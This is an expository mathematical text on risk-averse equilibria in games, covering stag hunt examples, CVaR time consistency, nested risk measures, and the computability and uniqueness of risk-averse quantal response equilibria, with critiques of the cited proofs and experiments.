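Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) C(Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)), summed over player i's actions,

where C covers only the opponents' randomness. This is linear in πᵢ, like an ordinary expected payoff, so a player is willing to mix whenever her best actions tie. More generally, a score that is concave in the player's own strategy is enough. Fiat and Papadimitriou prove this with a variant of Nash's argument. From a joint strategy x, each player moves to the strategy z that maximises her score minus the squared distance between z and xᵢ. Because of the distance term, there is exactly one such z, and it changes continuously with x, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point. Nobody can gain there. If some other strategy were better, a small step towards it would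 raise the score in proportion to the step, while the squared distance would cost much less.

In Crawford's game, the averaged score gives an equilibrium in which Row plays Up with probability 2/3 and Column plays Left with probability 8/15. If Row were risk-neutral, Column would play Left with probability 2/3.

Crawford's interpretation, equilibrium in beliefs, can explain why a player would be averse to the risk from other players' randomising but not from her own. She knows what she will do and need not randomise, and the probabilities describe what her opponents believe about her. The definition requires only that they expect her to use one of her best replies, and such an equilibrium exists for any continuous preferences. For players whose best replies are always pure, it coincides with the equilibrium we get by averaging the scores. It is unclear how much real people dislike their own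 mixing. Crawford cites three sets of experiments in which violations of expected utility split about equally between a taste for randomising and a distaste for it.

### One worst case or one for each action

The averaged score is what Mazumdar and colleagues call action-dependent risk aversion. Their main results use another form, aggregate risk aversion, in which the player first averages over her own mixing and then applies the risk measure:

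C(Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)).

The aggregate form treats her mixture as a blend of payoffs, like owning half of each farm. In Crawford's game, if Row plays Up with probability 2/3, her average payoff is 2/3 against either Left or Right. The aggregate form therefore gives a score of 2/3, with no adjustment for risk, although her actual payoff will be 0, 1 or 2.

The dual form shows the difference in another way. With aggregate risk aversion, a single adversary chooses one distribution of the opponents' actions to hurt the mixture as a whole:

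min over p of { πᵢᵀRᵢp + (1/τᵢ) Dᵢ(p, π₋ᵢ) }.

With action-dependent risk aversion, each action has its own adversary, which can choose the worst distribution for that action. The aggregate score is therefore at least as high as the action-dependent score, and the two are equal when the player doesn't mix. The aggregate score is concave in πᵢ because it is a minimum of linear functions, so equilibria exist.

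Suppose a hunter uses entropic risk with τ = 1 and her partner hunts stag with probability 0.9. If she hunts stag with probability 0.25, the three ways of treating her own mixing give different values.

| Treatment of her own mixing | Value of the mixture |
|---|---|
| Counted as risk | 2.71 |
| Action-dependent | 2.79 |
| Aggregate | 3.09 |

Hunting hare for certain is worth 3, so only the aggregate form makes this mixture attractive. For a partner who hunts stag with probability q, the best aggregate reply is to hunt stag with probability

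¼ ln(q / (3(1 − q))),

or with probability 0 or 1 if this falls outside that range. She begins to hunt stag at q = 0.75, like a risk-neutral hunter, but hunts it every time only from q = 0.994. With action-dependent risk aversion, she switches from always Hare to always Stag at 0.968. Mazumdar and colleagues describe the aggregate form as more conservative. In the stag hunt, that is true only for beliefs between 0.968 and 0.994; from 0.75 to 0.968, the aggregate hunter takes the risk of hunting stag more often.

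Whether the aggregate or the action-dependent form describes people better is an empirical question. Mazumdar and colleagues cite recent work in behavioural economics suggesting that it may be the aggregate form, but they choose that form mainly because it simplifies the analysis. The remaining stag hunt examples use the action-dependent form because it is easier to follow by hand.

### Risk of the total or risk at each step

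The most direct way to extend a risk measure to several steps is to apply it to the total payoff. *Finding equilibria* (2025) does this for stochastic games, generalising Nash equilibrium by replacing each player's expected payoff with a risk measure. However, under this approach a plan that is optimal at the start can stop being optimal halfway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

Suppose player 2 hunts hare at Start and hunts stag in Rich with probability 0.9. Player 1 evaluates her total payoff by CVaR at 60%. She should hunt hare at Start, since hunting stag would earn nothing and would not make Rich more likely. That gives her 3, and she then reaches Rich or Poor with probability 0.5 each. She still has to choose what to hunt in Rich.

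If she plans to hunt hare there, her total is 3 or 6 with equal probability. The worst 60% of outcomes consist of the 50% in which she gets 3 and another 10% in which she gets 6, so the plan scores (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 6)/0.6 = 3.5. If she plans to hunt stag, her total is 3 with probability 0.55 and 7 with probability 0.45, so that plan scores (0.55 × 3 + 0.05 × 7)/0.6 ≈ 3.33. Before the game, she should therefore plan to hunt hare.

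Suppose she reaches Rich. Hunting hare brings her total to 6 for certain. Hunting stag brings it to 3 with probability 0.1 and 7 with probability 0.9, which scores (0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 7)/0.6 ≈ 6.33. This is higher than 6, so she abandons her plan and hunts stag.

This happens because the worst 60% covers different outcomes at each point. From Start, Poor makes up most of it, and the rest is only the worst fifth of what can happen in Rich. Once she is in Rich, she considers the worst 60% of what can happen there. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time-consistent if, at every step and whatever has happened so far, the rest of the policy is still optimal. The optimal CVaR plan is not time-consistent.

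The one-step deviation principle also fails. Switching to Stag in Rich raises player 1's score there from 6 to 6.33 but lowers the score of her whole policy from 3.5 to 3.33, so we can no longer build a best response by working backwards from the last step. One remedy is to add a variable to the state. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that dynamic programming then works for most common risk measures. For CVaR, the variable can be the current risk level, which in our example would fall from 60% to 20% on reaching Rich. In a game, each player would need her own variable.

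The same difficulty appears in the dual form. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that minimising static CVaR risk amounts to planning against an adversary who changes the transition probabilities, under limits that link different steps and states. The adversary's options in Rich therefore depend on what they have already done at Start.

The alternative is nested risk. The player applies a risk measure at each step, to her immediate reward plus the score of what follows:

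C₁(R₁ + C₂(R₂ + C₃(R₃ + …))).

In the example, hunting stag in Rich scores 3.33 and hunting hare scores 3. Applying CVaR again to the move from Start gives 0.1 × 3.33/0.6 ≈ 0.56 for the plan to hunt stag and 0.1 × 3/0.6 = 0.50 for the plan to hunt hare. So she prefers hunting stag in Rich both before the game starts and when she gets there.

The one-step deviation proof now works almost as before. Its main step replaces the value of each later state with one at least as large. This requires only monotonicity, which holds for every one-step risk measure and for averaging over the player's own actions. For a Markov policy to be a best response, the risk measure at each step must also depend only on the current state and actions. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) calls such measures Markov risk measures.

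Nested risk is also, in a sense, the only option. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) states the requirement for risk measures rather than policies. If two payoff streams give the same payoff today, and the first scores at least as well as the second in every situation tomorrow, then the first must also score at least as well when evaluated today. Under a few basic conditions, any measure that satisfies this has the nested form, a result that goes back to Ruszczyński (2010).

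A drawback of nested scores is that they no longer depend only on how likely each total is. Winning 4 with probability 0.45 in a single draw scores 0.33 under CVaR at 60%. If the draw happens in two stages, first Rich with probability 0.5 and then a successful hunt with probability 0.9, the chance of winning is the same but the nested score is 0.56. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* adds that the order in which rewards arrive can matter, and *Ergodic Risk Measures* calls nested measures typically hard to interpret. Time consistency is also weak evidence that a policy is sensible. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* constructs nested measures under which that policy is time-consistent.

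### When both approaches agree

Entropic risk avoids this choice in one important case. Suppose player i does not randomise, rewards are not discounted, and the same τ applies to opponents' actions and to transitions. The nested recursion, with player i's own action fixed by her policy, is

exp(−τQᵢₕ(s, a)) = exp(−τRᵢₕ(s, a)) Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) exp(−τVᵢₕ₊₁(s′)),

exp(−τVᵢₕ(s)) = Σ π₋ᵢₕ(a₋ᵢ | s) exp(−τQᵢₕ(s, a)),

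with sums over next states and over the others' joint actions. Each line is an ordinary average. Substituting one into the other, step after step, turns the sum of rewards into a product of exponentials, and at the first step we get

exp(−τVᵢ₁(s₁)) = E[exp(−τ(Rᵢ₁ + … + Rᵢ_H))].

This is the entropic score of the total payoff.

For example, let τ = 1, let player 1 always hunt stag, and let player 2 hunt stag with probability 0.9 in each state. Player 1's total is 8 with probability 0.729, 4 with probability 0.216 and 0 with probability 0.055, so its certainty equivalent is

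−ln(0.729e⁻⁸ + 0.216e⁻⁴ + 0.055) ≈ 2.83.

If we work backwards, Rich is worth 2.15 to her. At Start, hunting stag together is worth 5.59 and hunting it alone is worth 0.58, and the certainty equivalent of these two outcomes is again 2.83. Her expected total is 6.70, and nearly all of the difference between 6.70 and 2.83 comes from the 5.5% chance of getting nothing.

All three conditions matter. If player 1 mixes evenly between Stag and Hare in a single hunt with a partner who always hunts stag, her expected payoff is 3.5, which is also her score if her own mixing does not count as risk. The entropic score of her actual payoff, which includes that risk, is 3.38. If τ differs between opponents and transitions, the exponentials no longer combine. With discounting, scoring the total payoff gives later gambles less weight inside the exponential, so the player becomes less risk-averse over time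 and her state must include the current step.

### The two-step stag hunt with τ = 1

Suppose both hunters will hunt stag if they reach Rich, so that Rich is worth 4. After both hunt stag at Start, the rest of the game is worth −ln(0.9e⁻⁴ + 0.1) ≈ 2.15, compared with 3.6 for a risk-neutral player. After any other joint action, it is worth −ln(0.5e⁻⁴ + 0.5) ≈ 0.67 instead of 2. Including the payoff at Start, hunting stag together is worth 6.15, hunting it alone 0.67 and hunting hare 3.67.

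To prefer Stag at Start, a hunter needs to believe that her partner will hunt stag with at least the following probability.

| Risk that the hunter minds | Probability needed at Start |
|---|---|
| None | 0.536 |
| The next state only | 0.548 |
| Her partner's action only | 0.954 |
| Both | 0.954 |

Almost all of the increase comes from the risk in her partner's action. Aversion to transition risk alone barely matters, because it lowers the value of the future after every joint action. Her choice depends on how much hunting stag together adds to that value, which falls only from 1.6 to 1.475.

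A valuable future also does much less to encourage cooperation. For a risk-neutral hunter, the second hunt reduces the probability she needs from 0.75 to 0.536. For a hunter with τ = 1, it reduces it only from 0.968 to 0.954. If hunting stag together improves the future by b, she needs a probability of

(1 − e⁻³) / (1 − e^(−4 − b)),

which never falls below 0.950, however large b is. Her risk-neutral counterpart needs 3/(4 + b), which a large enough b brings close to zero. A better reward for success does little for a player who worries mainly about failure.

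Always hunting stag is still an equilibrium, because a hunter who is certain that her partner will also hunt stag faces no risk from her partner. But if the partner makes a mistake just one time in twenty, Hare becomes the better choice in both states.

### An early general model

Huang, Pham and Haskell (2019), in *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences*, combined many of these ideas in a single model several years before Mazumdar and colleagues. Their games have any finite number of players, no last step, discounted rewards and nested risk. They assume that doubling all payoffs doubles the risk, which allows CVaR but rules out entropic risk. Their equilibrium is a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium that uses nested scores in place of expected payoffs.

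Their existence proof follows Fink's for risk-neutral games. When the other players' policies are fixed, discounting ensures that each player has a unique best value in every state. The proof then shows that best responses vary with the others' policies in the way Kakutani's fixed point theorem requires, and applies the theorem, which also requires each set of best responses to be convex.

This last condition is a problem because the text describes the risk as coming from state transitions and the other players' strategies, but the formula for the distribution also includes the player's own mixing. Under that formula, Crawford's game, repeated forever in a single state, satisfies the theorem's assumptions if Row uses CVaR at 60% and Column is risk-neutral. But the game has no equilibrium, because Row's only best replies to the critical mixture are Up and Down, which do not form a convex set,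 so the theorem as written cannot be right. If we leave out the player's own mixing, as the text suggests, her best replies are all the mixtures of her best actions, and this obstacle disappears.

Huang and colleagues also give a learning algorithm, risk-aware Nash Q-learning, for players who don't know the rewards or transition probabilities. Each player estimates every player's action values. In each round, the players observe the joint action, the rewards and the next state. An inner loop estimates the risk, and an outer loop computes a Nash equilibrium of the current stage game and uses it to update the action values. In that stage game, each player takes the expected value over all players' mixed strategies, so the algorithm adjusts for risk from the transitions but not from the opponents' actions.

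The estimates converge with probability 1, but only under strong conditions on every stage game that arises during learning. One sufficient condition is that each stage game has an equilibrium that gives every player her highest possible payoff, as (Stag, Stag) does in the stag hunt. The algorithm must also compute an equilibrium of a general matrix game in every round, which is PPAD-hard.

The experiment models a computer network in which a service provider gains from handling more packets and a router tries to keep waiting times short. Each chooses between two service rates, and the system holds up to 30 packets. The table gives average payoffs in 1,000 simulated runs, with the signs of the original costs reversed.

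| Players | Provider | Router | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both risk-neutral | 22.22 | −37.48 | −15.26 |
| Both using CVaR | 77.78 | −83.68 | −5.90 |

Risk aversion helped the provider, hurt the router and improved the combined result. It also raised the variance of payoffs from almost 0 to 408 for the provider and from 7 to 491 for the router. A single risk-averse decision-maker would normally accept a lower average payoff in exchange for less variation. In a game, each player's caution changes what the others do, and the new equilibrium can be riskier for everyone.

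Huang and colleagues also compare cases in which only one player is risk-averse, and conclude that the provider does best when risk-averse and the router when risk-neutral. That comparison is hard to interpret because they report the same CVaR setting for a router labelled risk-neutral as for the risk-averse players in the table above. In a separate test with transition risk only, the algorithm came within 25% of the equilibrium values in about half the time a standard numerical solver needed to find a local optimum.

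## Why are some risk-averse equilibria of matrix games easy to compute?

Mazumdar and colleagues showed that risk aversion can make an equilibrium easier to find when it is combined with noisy choice, but not on its own. The argument is easiest to follow in a game played once.

Their equilibrium uses the aggregate form of risk aversion, in which an imagined adversary picks one distribution p of the opponents' actions to hurt the player's whole mixture. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, or RQE, is a product strategy in which every player i maximises

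min over p of { πᵢᵀRᵢp + (1/τᵢ) Dᵢ(p, π₋ᵢ) } − εᵢνᵢ(πᵢ),

given what the others do. We can call this her adjusted score. The first part measures how well her mixture does after allowing for risk, and the second part turns her best response into a quantal response. Both parts are concave in her own strategy, so every finite matrix game has at least one RQE.

When players have infinitely many actions, an equilibrium may not exist. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) studies games in which actions are vectors of real numbers and payoffs are quadratic. If a certain matrix is positive definite, a player's best response is a normal distribution. Otherwise, her entropic risk is infinite whatever she does.

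### Why neither ingredient is enough

If we multiply all of a player's payoffs by c, her adjusted score becomes c times what it would be in the original game with τ replaced by cτ and ε by ε/c. Scaling up her payoffs therefore makes her more cautious and her play less noisy.

If the players are noisy but not risk-averse, we can therefore multiply the payoffs until the noise hardly matters, and computing an equilibrium is then about as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. If the players are risk-averse but not noisy, we can shrink the payoffs until the players are almost risk-neutral, which leads to the same difficulty. Shrinking works because the entropic score of a gamble with payoffs between 0 and B is at most τB²/8 below its expected payoff, and this gap is a small fraction of B when B is small.

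So no value of ε or τ alone makes every matrix game easy. But the product ετ stays the same when we rescale the payoffs, and we use this product below.

Even games that are easy to solve without risk aversion may no longer be easy with it. Mazumdar and colleagues give an example with two actions each, in which player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their actions match, and both get 0 otherwise. Both players use entropic risk, with τ₁ = 10. Let τ₂ = 1, and suppose player 2 chooses the first action with probability 0.3. The results below show what happens when player 1 raises her own probability of the first action from 0.1 to 0.5.

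| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's expected payoff | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Player 1's risk-adjusted score | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Player 2's expected payoff | −0.66 | −0.50 |
| Player 2's risk-adjusted score | −0.67 | −0.52 |

One player still wins whatever money the other loses. But player 1 is willing to give up some expected payoff for a result that no longer depends on player 2, and both players get higher scores, so the linear programme that solves zero-sum games no longer applies.

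### Giving each player an adversary

The solution is to treat the imagined adversaries as real players. For two players, this gives a game with four. Player 1 chooses π₁ and adversary 1 chooses p₁, a distribution over player 2's actions. Their payoffs are

F₁ = π₁ᵀR₁p₁ + (1/τ₁) D₁(p₁, π₂) − ε₁ν₁(π₁),

G₁ = −π₁ᵀR₁p₁ − (1/τ₁) D₁(p₁, π₂) + ξ₁ν₂(π₂).

Player 2 and adversary 2 have payoffs F₂ and G₂ of the same form. The last term of G₁ depends only on player 2's strategy, so it does not affect adversary 1's choices, but it is necessary for the proof.

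In a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, π₁ and π₂ form an RQE of the original game. Adversary 1 minimises F₁, so F₁ equals player 1's adjusted score. Player 1 cannot raise F₁ by switching strategies while p₁ stays fixed, and an adversary who responded to the switch could only lower it, so switching cannot improve her adjusted score. Conversely, by the minimax theorem, every RQE extends to a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game with suitable strategies for the adversaries.

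The new Nash problem seems larger than the original, but its advantage is that player 2's strategy, π₂, no longer multiplies player 1's payoff matrix. Player 1 faces p₁ instead, and π₂ affects her only through the penalty that ties p₁ to π₂.

### Why the averages form an equilibrium

No-regret learning leads to coarse correlated equilibria (CCE), but in an ordinary game we usually cannot turn a CCE into a Nash equilibrium by averaging each player's play. In the stag hunt, for example, it is a CCE for both hunters to let a shared fair coin decide whether they hunt stag or hare. If each hunter instead independently hunts stag half the time, they are not in equilibrium, because each would get a higher expected payoff from hunting hare.

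Averaging works in the enlarged game under certain conditions. Let σ be a CCE, which here is a distribution over the four strategies (π₁, π₂, p₁, p₂), such as the record of many rounds of learning. E denotes the average under σ, and a hat marks each average strategy, so π̂₁ = E[π₁]. We assume that D₁ and D₂ are jointly convex, meaning convex in both arguments at once. The proof also uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, and the reverse holds for a concave function.

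First, player 1 cannot gain by committing to a fixed strategy π′₁. With π′₁ fixed, F₁ is jointly convex in p₁ and π₂, so Jensen's inequality gives

E[F₁] ≥ E[F₁(π′₁, p₁, π₂)] ≥ F₁(π′₁, p̂₁, π̂₂).

Second, adversary 1 cannot gain by committing to a fixed p′₁. We would like to say in the same way that

E[G₁] ≥ G₁(π̂₁, p′₁, π̂₂).

This requires G₁ to be convex in π₁ and π₂ when p′₁ is fixed. It is linear in π₁, but the penalty now has a minus sign and bends the wrong way in π₂. The extra term ξ₁ν₂(π₂) is there to correct this. Let ξ₁* be the smallest ξ₁ for which

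ξ₁ν₂(π₂) − (1/τ₁) D₁(p′₁, π₂)

is convex in π₂ for every p′₁. We set ξ₁ = ξ₁* and do the same for the other pair.

Third, we add each player's payoff to her adversary's. The terms with payoff matrices cancel, and so do the penalties:

F₁ + G₁ = −ε₁ν₁(π₁) + ξ₁*ν₂(π₂),

F₂ + G₂ = −ε₂ν₂(π₂) + ξ₂*ν₁(π₁).

Give the first pair a weight w > 0. The weighted total is

−(wε₁ − ξ₂*) ν₁(π₁) − (ε₂ − wξ₁*) ν₂(π₂).

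This is concave if neither bracket is negative, which means that w must lie between ξ₂*/ε₁ and ε₂/ξ₁*. Such a w exists exactly when

ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁*ξ₂*.

By Jensen's inequality, the average of the weighted total is at most its value at the average strategies. But setting π′₁ = π̂₁ and p′₁ = p̂₁ in the first two steps shows that the average of each payoff is at least its value at the average strategies. Both can be true only if each of the four payoffs has an average equal to its value at the average strategies. Replacing E[F₁] with F₁(π̂₁, p̂₁, π̂₂) in the first step then shows that player 1 cannot gain by leaving π̂₁, and the same holds for the other three players. The average strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, and π̂₁ and π̂₂ are an RQE.

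The argument still works with small errors. Suppose the condition holds with w = 1 and nobody in the enlarged game could have gained more than δ by committing. The same steps then show that neither player can raise her adjusted score by more than 8δ by deviating from the average strategies. Players and adversaries can therefore run any no-regret algorithm for a finite number of rounds and use the average strategies as an approximate equilibrium.

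### How much noise and caution the proof needs

To use the condition, we have to know ξ*. Mazumdar and colleagues work it out for two combinations of penalty and regulariser, and in both it is 1/τ.

The first combines entropic risk, whose penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with the log-barrier regulariser ν(π) = −Σ ln π(a), which keeps every action's probability above zero. As a function of π, KL(p, π) is −Σ p(a) ln π(a) plus a constant. So

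ξν(π) − (1/τ) KL(p, π) = −Σ (ξ − p(a)/τ) ln π(a) + constant.

Since −ln is convex, this is convex if ξ ≥ p(a)/τ for every action a. The adversary may put all its probability on one action, so we need ξ ≥ 1/τ.

The second combination uses the reverse divergence, Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/p(a)), with the entropy regulariser ν(π) = Σ π(a) ln π(a) that produces logit responses. Here

ξν(π) − (1/τ) D(p, π) = (ξ − 1/τ) Σ π(a) ln π(a) + a linear function of π,

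which is convex exactly when ξ ≥ 1/τ. In both cases the condition becomes

ε₁τ₁ε₂τ₂ ≥ 1.

The condition does not depend on the payoffs or the number of actions. A high value of ετ for one player can also make up for a low value for the other. For example, if ε₁τ₁ = 4, then ε₂τ₂ = 1/4 is enough.

The condition does not cover the most familiar combination, entropic risk with logit responses. The second derivative of ξν(π) − (1/τ)KL(p, π) with respect to π(a) is then ξ/π(a) − p(a)/(τπ(a)²). For any ξ, this is negative when π(a) is small enough, so ξ* is infinite. Limiting the payoffs could keep the probabilities away from zero, but then the condition would depend on the game again.

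Mazumdar and colleagues also consider action-dependent risk aversion, in which each action has its own adversary. The conditions are stricter, and the researchers do not calculate them for particular penalties. A practical advantage is that players can learn directly from their adjusted scores without simulating adversaries, because the worst case for an action does not depend on how often the player uses it.

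### Three or more players

For n players, the enlarged game has 2n. Adversary i now gets a correction term ξᵢⱼνⱼ(πⱼ) for every opponent j, and ξ*ᵢⱼ is the smallest coefficient that works. Adding up all 2n payoffs with equal weights leaves

−Σᵢ (εᵢ − Σⱼ ξ*ⱼᵢ) νᵢ(πᵢ),

where the inner sum runs over all players j other than i. This is concave if

εᵢ ≥ Σⱼ ξ*ⱼᵢ for every player i.

If ξ* = 1/τ and all players are alike, the condition is ετ ≥ n − 1, so with ten players ετ must be at least 9.

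The proof has a gap here for entropic risk. Its first step requires the penalty to be jointly convex in p and in the opponents' separate strategies. With one opponent, KL satisfies this. With two, the penalty is KL(p, π₂ × π₃), where π₂ × π₃ is the joint distribution that results when players 2 and 3 randomise independently. Consider two cases:

- Players 2 and 3 both choose A for certain, and so they do under p. The penalty is 0.
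- Players 2 and 3 both choose B for certain, and so they do under p. The penalty is again 0.

At the midpoint between them, p puts probability 1/2 on (A, A) and 1/2 on (B, B). But each opponent independently chooses A half the time, so all four combinations have probability 1/4. The penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69, while joint convexity would require it to be 0. Replacing "for certain" with "almost always" avoids the boundary of the log-barrier without changing anything important. The step from two players to three does not account for the fact that an average of product distributions is generally not a product distribution.

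Restricting the adversary to independent distributions does not help, because player 1's payoff would then contain products of p₂ and p₃, which are not jointly convex, even though the penalty would be. The penalty KL(p₂, π₂) + KL(p₃, π₃) does work, where p₂ and p₃ are the opponents' separate action frequencies under p. It penalizes the adversary only for changing how often each opponent uses each action. This penalty is jointly convex, and ξ* is still 1/τ. However, the adversary can then correlate the opponents' actions without penalty, so a player worries that they are colluding even when τ is close to zero.

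### Monotonicity and uniqueness

The averaging proof does not say whether a game has more than one RQE. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, take another approach that settles this for two players. Let z be the list of all four strategies in the enlarged game, and let g(z) be the list of gradients, each one showing how a player's or adversary's payoff changes with their own strategy. The game is strictly monotone if

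(z − z′)ᵀ(g(z) − g(z′)) < 0 for any two different z and z′,

and α-strongly monotone if the left side is at most −α‖z − z′‖². Roughly, the more someone shifts towards an action, the less attractive a further shift becomes, and this effect outweighs the influence that the players have on one another.

Strict monotonicity makes the equilibrium of the enlarged game unique. At an equilibrium z, no player can improve their payoff with a small move, so (z′ − z)ᵀg(z) ≤ 0 for every z′. If z′ is also an equilibrium, then (z − z′)ᵀg(z′) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (z − z′)ᵀ(g(z) − g(z′)) ≥ 0, which strict monotonicity rules out unless z = z′. Since every RQE corresponds to an equilibrium of the enlarged game, the RQE is unique too.

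Strong monotonicity also limits how far the equilibrium can move when the payoffs change. If R and R′ are two pairs of payoff matrices, and no entry differs by more than Δ, Zhang and Mazumdar prove that their equilibria satisfy

‖π − π′‖ ≤ 2(√A₁ + √A₂) Δ/α,

where A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions. With two actions each, an error of 0.01 in the payoffs moves the equilibrium by at most about 0.057/α. Nash equilibria have no such guarantee. The bound matters in a Markov game, where the payoffs at one step depend on calculations about later ones.

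Once again the payoff matrices drop out. The term π₁ᵀR₁p₁ enters player 1's payoff with a plus sign and the adversary's with a minus sign, and the two contributions to the sum cancel. What remains depends only on the penalties and regularisers. For entropic risk with the log-barrier, we can check this one action at a time. Let u be a small relative change in player 1's probability of an action, and let v be the change in the probability p that adversary 2 gives to it. Together they contribute

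−(ε₁u² − uv/τ₂ + v²/(τ₂p)).

Since p is at most 1, this is negative for all changes if 4ε₁τ₂ > 1. The other pair needs 4ε₂τ₁ > 1.

These two conditions neither imply nor follow from the one in the averaging proof. Multiplying only player 1's payoffs by a constant changes ε₁ and τ₁ in opposite directions, which can make a condition fail even though the game is essentially unchanged. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, remove this problem by giving the two player–adversary pairs different weights in the monotonicity sum. Choosing the best weights has the same effect as choosing the best scale, and only the product of the two conditions is still needed.

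| Approach | Condition for two players | If both players are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging a CCE | ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1 | ετ ≥ 1 |
| Monotonicity, equal weights | 4ε₁τ₂ > 1 and 4ε₂τ₁ > 1 | ετ > 1/4 |
| Monotonicity, any weights | 16ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1 | ετ > 1/4 |

The last condition is the weakest of the three. It also applies to the reverse divergence with entropy, but the game is then only strictly monotone, which makes the RQE unique but does not guarantee a bound on how far it can move. Zhang and Mazumdar note that simple gradient steps approach the equilibrium at a geometric rate when the game is strongly monotone. The strategies themselves converge, so there is no need to average them.

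Entropic risk with logit responses still fails the conditions, for the same reason as before. The 2025 paper suggests that a large enough ε makes the game strongly monotone for almost any common penalty and regulariser, but this pair is a counterexample. Zhang and Mazumdar still use the pair in their larger experiments because the log-barrier is numerically unstable, and training went more smoothly than without risk aversion. The conditions are sufficient, and equilibria of games that don't meet them may also be easy to compute.

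Monotonicity also repairs the gap for three players, at least for entropic risk with the log-barrier. Each adversary's penalty now involves the relative changes u₂ and u₃ of two opponents, and (u₂ + u₃)² is at most 2u₂² + 2u₃². Following this through, the enlarged game is strongly monotone if

εᵢ > ½ Σⱼ 1/τⱼ for every player i, summed over the other players.

This is half of what the averaging theorem requires. For n players the factor ½ becomes (n − 1)/4, so with up to four players the theorem's condition is more than enough. Under this condition there is only one RQE and gradient methods can find it, but we have not shown that the averages of every CCE form an RQE.

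Zhang and Mazumdar illustrate the two-player case with an inspection game. One player decides whether to break a rule, and the other, an inspector, decides whether to audit. The first player gets 3 for complying, 5 for breaking the rule without being audited, and 0 for breaking it and being audited. The inspector wants to audit only rule-breakers. Without noise or risk aversion, gradient steps never converge. They do converge with ε = 0.2, and faster when τ is larger. When the players are more risk-averse, the first complies more often and the inspector audits less often.

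### The price in caution

Zhang and Mazumdar describe the condition as linking two extremes in which equilibria are easy to compute. If ε is very large, the players choose almost at random, whatever the payoffs are. If τ is very large, each player prepares for the worst and pays almost no attention to what the others are likely to do. In both cases the players hardly react to one another, which weakens the circular dependence between their strategies that makes equilibria hard to find.

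But this means that players who want to be nearly rational have to be very cautious. If ε falls to a hundredth of its value, τ has to rise a hundredfold to keep ετ the same. The log-barrier keeps every action's probability at least roughly proportional to ε, so the adversary can switch to the worst action for a penalty of about (1/τ) ln(1/ε). With ετ fixed, this penalty goes to zero as ε does. In the limit, each player uses a security strategy, which maximises the payoff she can guarantee whatever the others do.

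In the stag hunt, the security strategy is Hare. The table shows the RQE for two hunters with entropic risk, the log-barrier and ετ = 1.

| ε | τ | Probability of Stag | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.484 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.256 | 2.49 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.033 | 2.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.003 | 2.99 |

Hunting stag together would give a payoff of 4. If both hunters keep ε = τ = 1 and we multiply every payoff by ten, they behave like the hunters in the third row of the table.

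The weaker condition does not avoid this. Suppose both hunters have the same ε and τ, with ετ > 1/4, so there is only one RQE. If each hunted stag half the time, Stag would be worth at most 2 before any adjustment for risk, so both would want to hunt hare more often. If they almost never hunted stag, the log-barrier would make them want to hunt it more often. The only equilibrium therefore lies between these two cases, with both hunting stag less often than hare.

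Risk-neutral hunters with ε = 0.05 have three equilibria. In the best one, each hunts stag with probability 0.94 and has an expected payoff of 3.70. Once τ exceeds 5, that equilibrium disappears and only one remains, in which each hunts stag with probability below 0.02.

Caution doesn't always lower players' rewards. In a two-player zero-sum game, security strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so players lose nothing in the limit of extreme caution. With the rewards from one of Zhang and Mazumdar's experiments, caution helps. Two players who cooperate get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.5, and if both defect, they get nothing. In the game's pure Nash equilibria, one player defects and the other cooperates, for a total of 3.5. But a player who cooperates is sure to get at least 0.5, while one who defects may get nothing, so very cautious players both cooperate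 and get 4 in total.

### Do people play this way?

Mazumdar and colleagues argue that the easily computed class of RQE is rich enough to describe real behaviour. For each of 13 two-player games from laboratory experiments (12 by Selten and Chmura and one by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey), they find values of ε₁, ε₂, τ₁ and τ₂, all satisfying ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1, for which the RQE matches the average play to within 1%.

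This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each player has two actions in every game, so the data from each game are two numbers: how often each player chose her first action. Four adjustable parameters can usually match two numbers, often in many ways.

In the game by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, many different pairs of τ₁ and ε₁ can explain the same behaviour. Player 1 chooses between a safe action, which pays 200 or 160 depending on player 2's choice, and a risky one, which pays 370 or 10. Suppose, hypothetically, that player 2 makes the choice that favours the risky action 60% of the time, yet player 1 plays safe 60% of the time. The risky action has the higher expected payoff, so a quantal response can explain this only with risk aversion. If we divide the payoffs by 100 and use entropic risk with the log-barrier, τ₁ = 0.48 and ε₁ = 0.26 (product 0.13) reproduce player 1's behaviour exactly,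 but so do τ₁ = 1.07 and ε₁ = 1.03 (product 1.10). As τ₁ grows further, the ε₁ that fits never exceeds 1.8, but it does not shrink, so we can make the product as large as we like.

The same frequencies therefore fit parameters both inside and outside the easy region, so we learn little about the players from finding a fit inside it. The precision of the fit is also uncertain. In the 2024 version of the paper, Mazumdar and colleagues report that the computed strategies differed by about 2% between runs, more than the 1% they claim for the fit.

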